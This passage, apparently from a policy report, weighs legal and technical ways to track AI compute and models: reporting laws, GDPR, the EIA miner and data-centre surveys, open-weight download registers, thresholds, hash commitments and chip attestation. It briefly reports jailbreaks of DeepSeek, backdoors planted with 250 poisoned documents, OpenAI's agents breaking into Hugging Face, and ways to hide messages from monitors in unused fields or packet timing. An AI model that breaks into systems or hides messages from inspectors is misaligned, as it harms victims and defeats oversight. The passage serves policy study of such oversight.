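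A law requiring regular reports would probably be legally safer than broad one-off demands. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions. But in 2015 it ruled that hotels must have a chance to challenge a police demand for guest records before facing a penalty, and a cloud reporting law would probably need a similar safeguard. The Stored Communications Act generally bars public cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process, so officials can't rely on companies to volunteer them.

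### EU data protection and confidentiality

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, not companies, so it doesn't normally cover a data centre's power use. But an employee's name, a hobbyist's username or a home internet address can be personal data. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that even a changing internet address can count as personal data if the website operator has legal means of identifying the visitor.

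Under the GDPR, an agency that collects such data needs a legal basis, such as a task set by law. It must collect no more than it needs and generally can't reuse the data for an unrelated purpose. The GDPR doesn't cover national security work, and police follow separate EU rules.

Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets. Officials must keep the information they receive under the Act confidential, request only what is strictly necessary to assess risks, and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties don't prevent the Commission from publishing the number of notified models. But the deletion duty could make long-term statistics harder to produce, because capture-recapture requires officials to keep individual records long enough to match them with other lists.

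### Is scanning legal?

US law forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Courts have tended to treat information that anyone can reach without a password as open, so requesting the list of models from an Ollama server is probably lawful, but guessing a password almost certainly isn't. EU law requires countries to criminalise unauthorised access when someone gets past a security measure, and an open server has none. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no such condition, so researchers there face more risk.

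Identifying the model is legally riskier than finding the server. Parikh's method sends the model up to 96 questions, and each answer uses the owner's electricity and chips. Investigators pay for answers from a commercial service, but the owner of a private server hasn't agreed to provide them. No court appears to have ruled on whether questioning a model this way is legal.

### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

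The closest US precedent for a compulsory survey of AI power use is a 2024 survey of bitcoin miners, which lasted only five weeks. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, wanted better figures on bitcoin mining. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) put mining at 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity use. On 26 January 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal surveys, gave emergency approval, so the survey could begin without the usual public comment period. The survey required 82 companies to report every month, according to the EIA's official notice (2024).

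For each site, the form asked for the coordinates, electricity use, main energy suppliers, number and age of the machines, and their computing speed, according to TheEnergyMag's *What the US Wants to Know Exactly in the Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024). Companies that refused to answer risked fines. The same questions, asked about AI chips instead of mining machines, would give an investigator nearly everything needed to estimate how much training a site could do.

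On 22 February the trade association Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued. They objected to giving up "confidential, sensitive, and proprietary information", according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Group Wins Pause on Energy Use Data Disclosure to DOE* (2024). They also disputed that there was an emergency. The EIA had cited high electricity demand during a cold spell, and the plaintiffs replied that miners are among the first customers to cut their use in cold weather.

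The next day a federal judge in Texas temporarily stopped the EIA from requiring Riot and the association's members to answer. In a settlement on 1 March, the agency agreed to destroy the data it had received and to allow public comment before any similar survey, according to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit, Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024). The environmental group Sierra Club (2024) had defended the survey, arguing that bitcoin mining was already raising prices and reliability risks on the Texas grid.

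The parties settled before the court decided whether miners had a right to keep these facts secret. A letter to the EIA from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites a 1974 law that lets the agency require data from major energy users. A survey of AI power use would therefore probably survive a similar lawsuit if the agency followed the normal procedure, which takes much longer.

The EIA has been more careful with data centres. In March 2026 it announced voluntary pilot surveys and identified 196 companies to approach (EIA, 2026). In an April letter, it called the pilots a necessary step towards a compulsory national survey (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of data centres of at least 1 megawatt, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The notice doesn't say whether answering would be compulsory. The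 public can comment until 26 January 2027.

Even a compulsory version would be of limited use for finding hidden models. The EIA would collect data for the previous year, so a three-month training run could be long over before the data arrived. The agency would publish only totals, and a confidentiality law generally restricts the use of survey answers to statistics. It could report how much power data centres consume but could not normally tell investigators which site looked suspicious.

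An audit in Texas offers some evidence that companies will tell officials things they won't tell the public. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data centre projects and received responses for 95% of them. It also asked for permission to publish individual answers, but by 3 December 2026 the developers of only six projects had said they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought developers were worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead. Confidentiality may not fully explain the high response rate, because the governor had ordered the audit.

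### Should people who use open weights have to register?

Hugging Face already lets developers require a username and email address before a download. A government could require registration from everyone who downloads a powerful model, or only from people who modify one. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model was downloaded 7.4 million times in one month. If those downloads came from only a tenth as many people, registering everyone who downloaded it would give officials about 740,000 names for that model alone.

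Open-source developers and civil liberties groups often treat publishing and reading code as free speech. In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped the mathematician Daniel Bernstein win rulings that encryption source code was protected speech. Courts have not settled whether model weights are also protected. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, partly because they might be afraid to ask. People who had to register to download a Chinese model might have similar fears.

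Users also have practical reasons to object. Hospitals, universities and governments choose open-weight models partly to keep sensitive data on their own machines, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The break-in also supports the objection that hackers could steal a list of users.

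Security officials and safety researchers worry most about misuse, because nobody can recall a published model. When US government testers used common tricks to get around models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open Chinese models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. A register could give investigators a starting point after an attack.

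The register could also protect users. Researchers have shown that 250 poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. If someone found a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, officials could use the register to warn the water companies and hospitals running that model.

Critics reply that dangerous users wouldn't register. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, but within about two weeks somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Supporters can answer that rules for buyers of explosive ingredients are useful even though some people evade them. But model weights don't run out as chemicals do, so one registered download can supply unlimited unregistered copies.

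Registering only people who modify models would affect fewer people, but officials could not easily tell who had fine-tuned a model at home. The registry would also include thousands of students and hobbyists whose changes affect only a model's tone or language.

Khawam would put the duties on companies, arguing that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Checking every user is hard even for a company that holds the weights. For example, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. There are far fewer hosts, cloud companies and chip sellers than users, and cloud companies and chip sellers already keep records of their large customers.

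This approach works best for the largest models. Retraining all of Kimi K3's weights takes at least 560 H100s, and anyone who buys or rents that many has to deal with a seller or a cloud company. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good home computer, so at most the download site would have a record. Security officials can object that rules for companies leave a large gap. Open-source developers worry that hosts would remove lawful models to avoid fines and that small hosts couldn't afford the checks.

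The Manhattan Institute proposes putting the main duty on developers. American companies would get antitrust protection for working together on security if they regularly released capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. This plan requires no information about users, but it wouldn't cover Chinese developers, whose models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026.

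Registering users adds little if the aim is only to count derivatives. A host can report how many derivatives of each base model it stores without naming anyone who downloaded them, and a list of downloaders doesn't show who modified the model.

### Reporting totals only

Publishing totals instead of individual answers is the best-tested way to reveal less, because statistics agencies have done it for decades. A total can still expose a company if few others contribute to it. If two companies run all the data centres in a state and the published total is 300 megawatts, the one that uses 100 can work out that its rival uses 200. Agencies therefore withhold some totals, and they might have to do so often for frontier AI because it has so few developers.

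Analysts also can't remove duplicates if they only have totals. If one agency reports 40 models and another reports 35, the combined number could be anywhere from 40 to 75. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two organisations learn how many entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Google has used a version to measure advertising, but nobody appears to have applied it to AI registers. The method would miss a match if one list used a model's public name and the other used an internal code name.

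### High thresholds

A high threshold spares small firms and individuals from reporting. The EIA's proposed 1-megawatt threshold would leave out sites with fewer than about 1,000 H100s. A bill in Congress would require annual environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Federal energy regulators have approved a similar 50-megawatt threshold for utilities' reports on large customers, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

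The higher limit would miss much more. A 49-megawatt site with about 49,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 59 days without filing a report. A site just under 1 megawatt would need nearly eight years for the same run. An operator could also split a large site into smaller ones to stay below the limit. Both the EIA's proposal and the bill partly address such splitting by treating connected buildings as one site.

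### Commitments that inspectors check later

A data centre can withhold its records from inspectors at first and still prove later that it hasn't altered them. It gives the inspectors a hash of each record and keeps the record itself. Later the inspectors choose some hashes and demand the original records, which must still match them. To protect trade secrets, a separate facility that both sides trust can examine the originals and tell the inspectors only whether the records follow the rules.

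*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for all data entering or leaving a data centre. A device on the connection would hash the traffic and remove ways for the operator to hide messages, such as in unused fields or the timing of data packets. The operator could watch the line to the inspectors to check that only hashes went through. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

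Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to move the results of a secret training run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not directly detect the run. Inspectors would still have to guard the site against other connections, and the design doesn't address undeclared data centres. Repeating an AI computation to check a record can give slightly different results, which leaves some room for cheating.

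Checking only a sample protects more information but misses more violations. If an operator has 100 records that break the rules and inspectors examine a random 1% of all records, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With ten such records, the chance is about 10%.

### Hardware that proves facts about a run

Another option is a security processor attached to each AI chip, as described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). The processor could produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done, for example that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, without revealing the weights or data.

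The full system is only a proposal, but parts of it exist. Nvidia's H100 can produce a signed statement about its own software and settings. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security features are probably not strong enough for agreements between rival countries. One of their solutions is to fit the chip with two security processors, each designed by a different bloc, and lock it if the processors' results disagree.

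Inspectors would also have to check that factories build the processors correctly. If they examined one in every thousand finished processors, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered processors, but only a 0.1% chance if just one had been altered. A developer would need many altered processors to train a large model in secret, but one might be enough to steal a finished model.

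The statements would cover only chips that contain the hardware, so governments would have to register older AI chips separately. Small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain. Some versions of the hardware could restrict what a chip does, so a country might fear that a rival would use a hidden flaw to switch off the country's chips.
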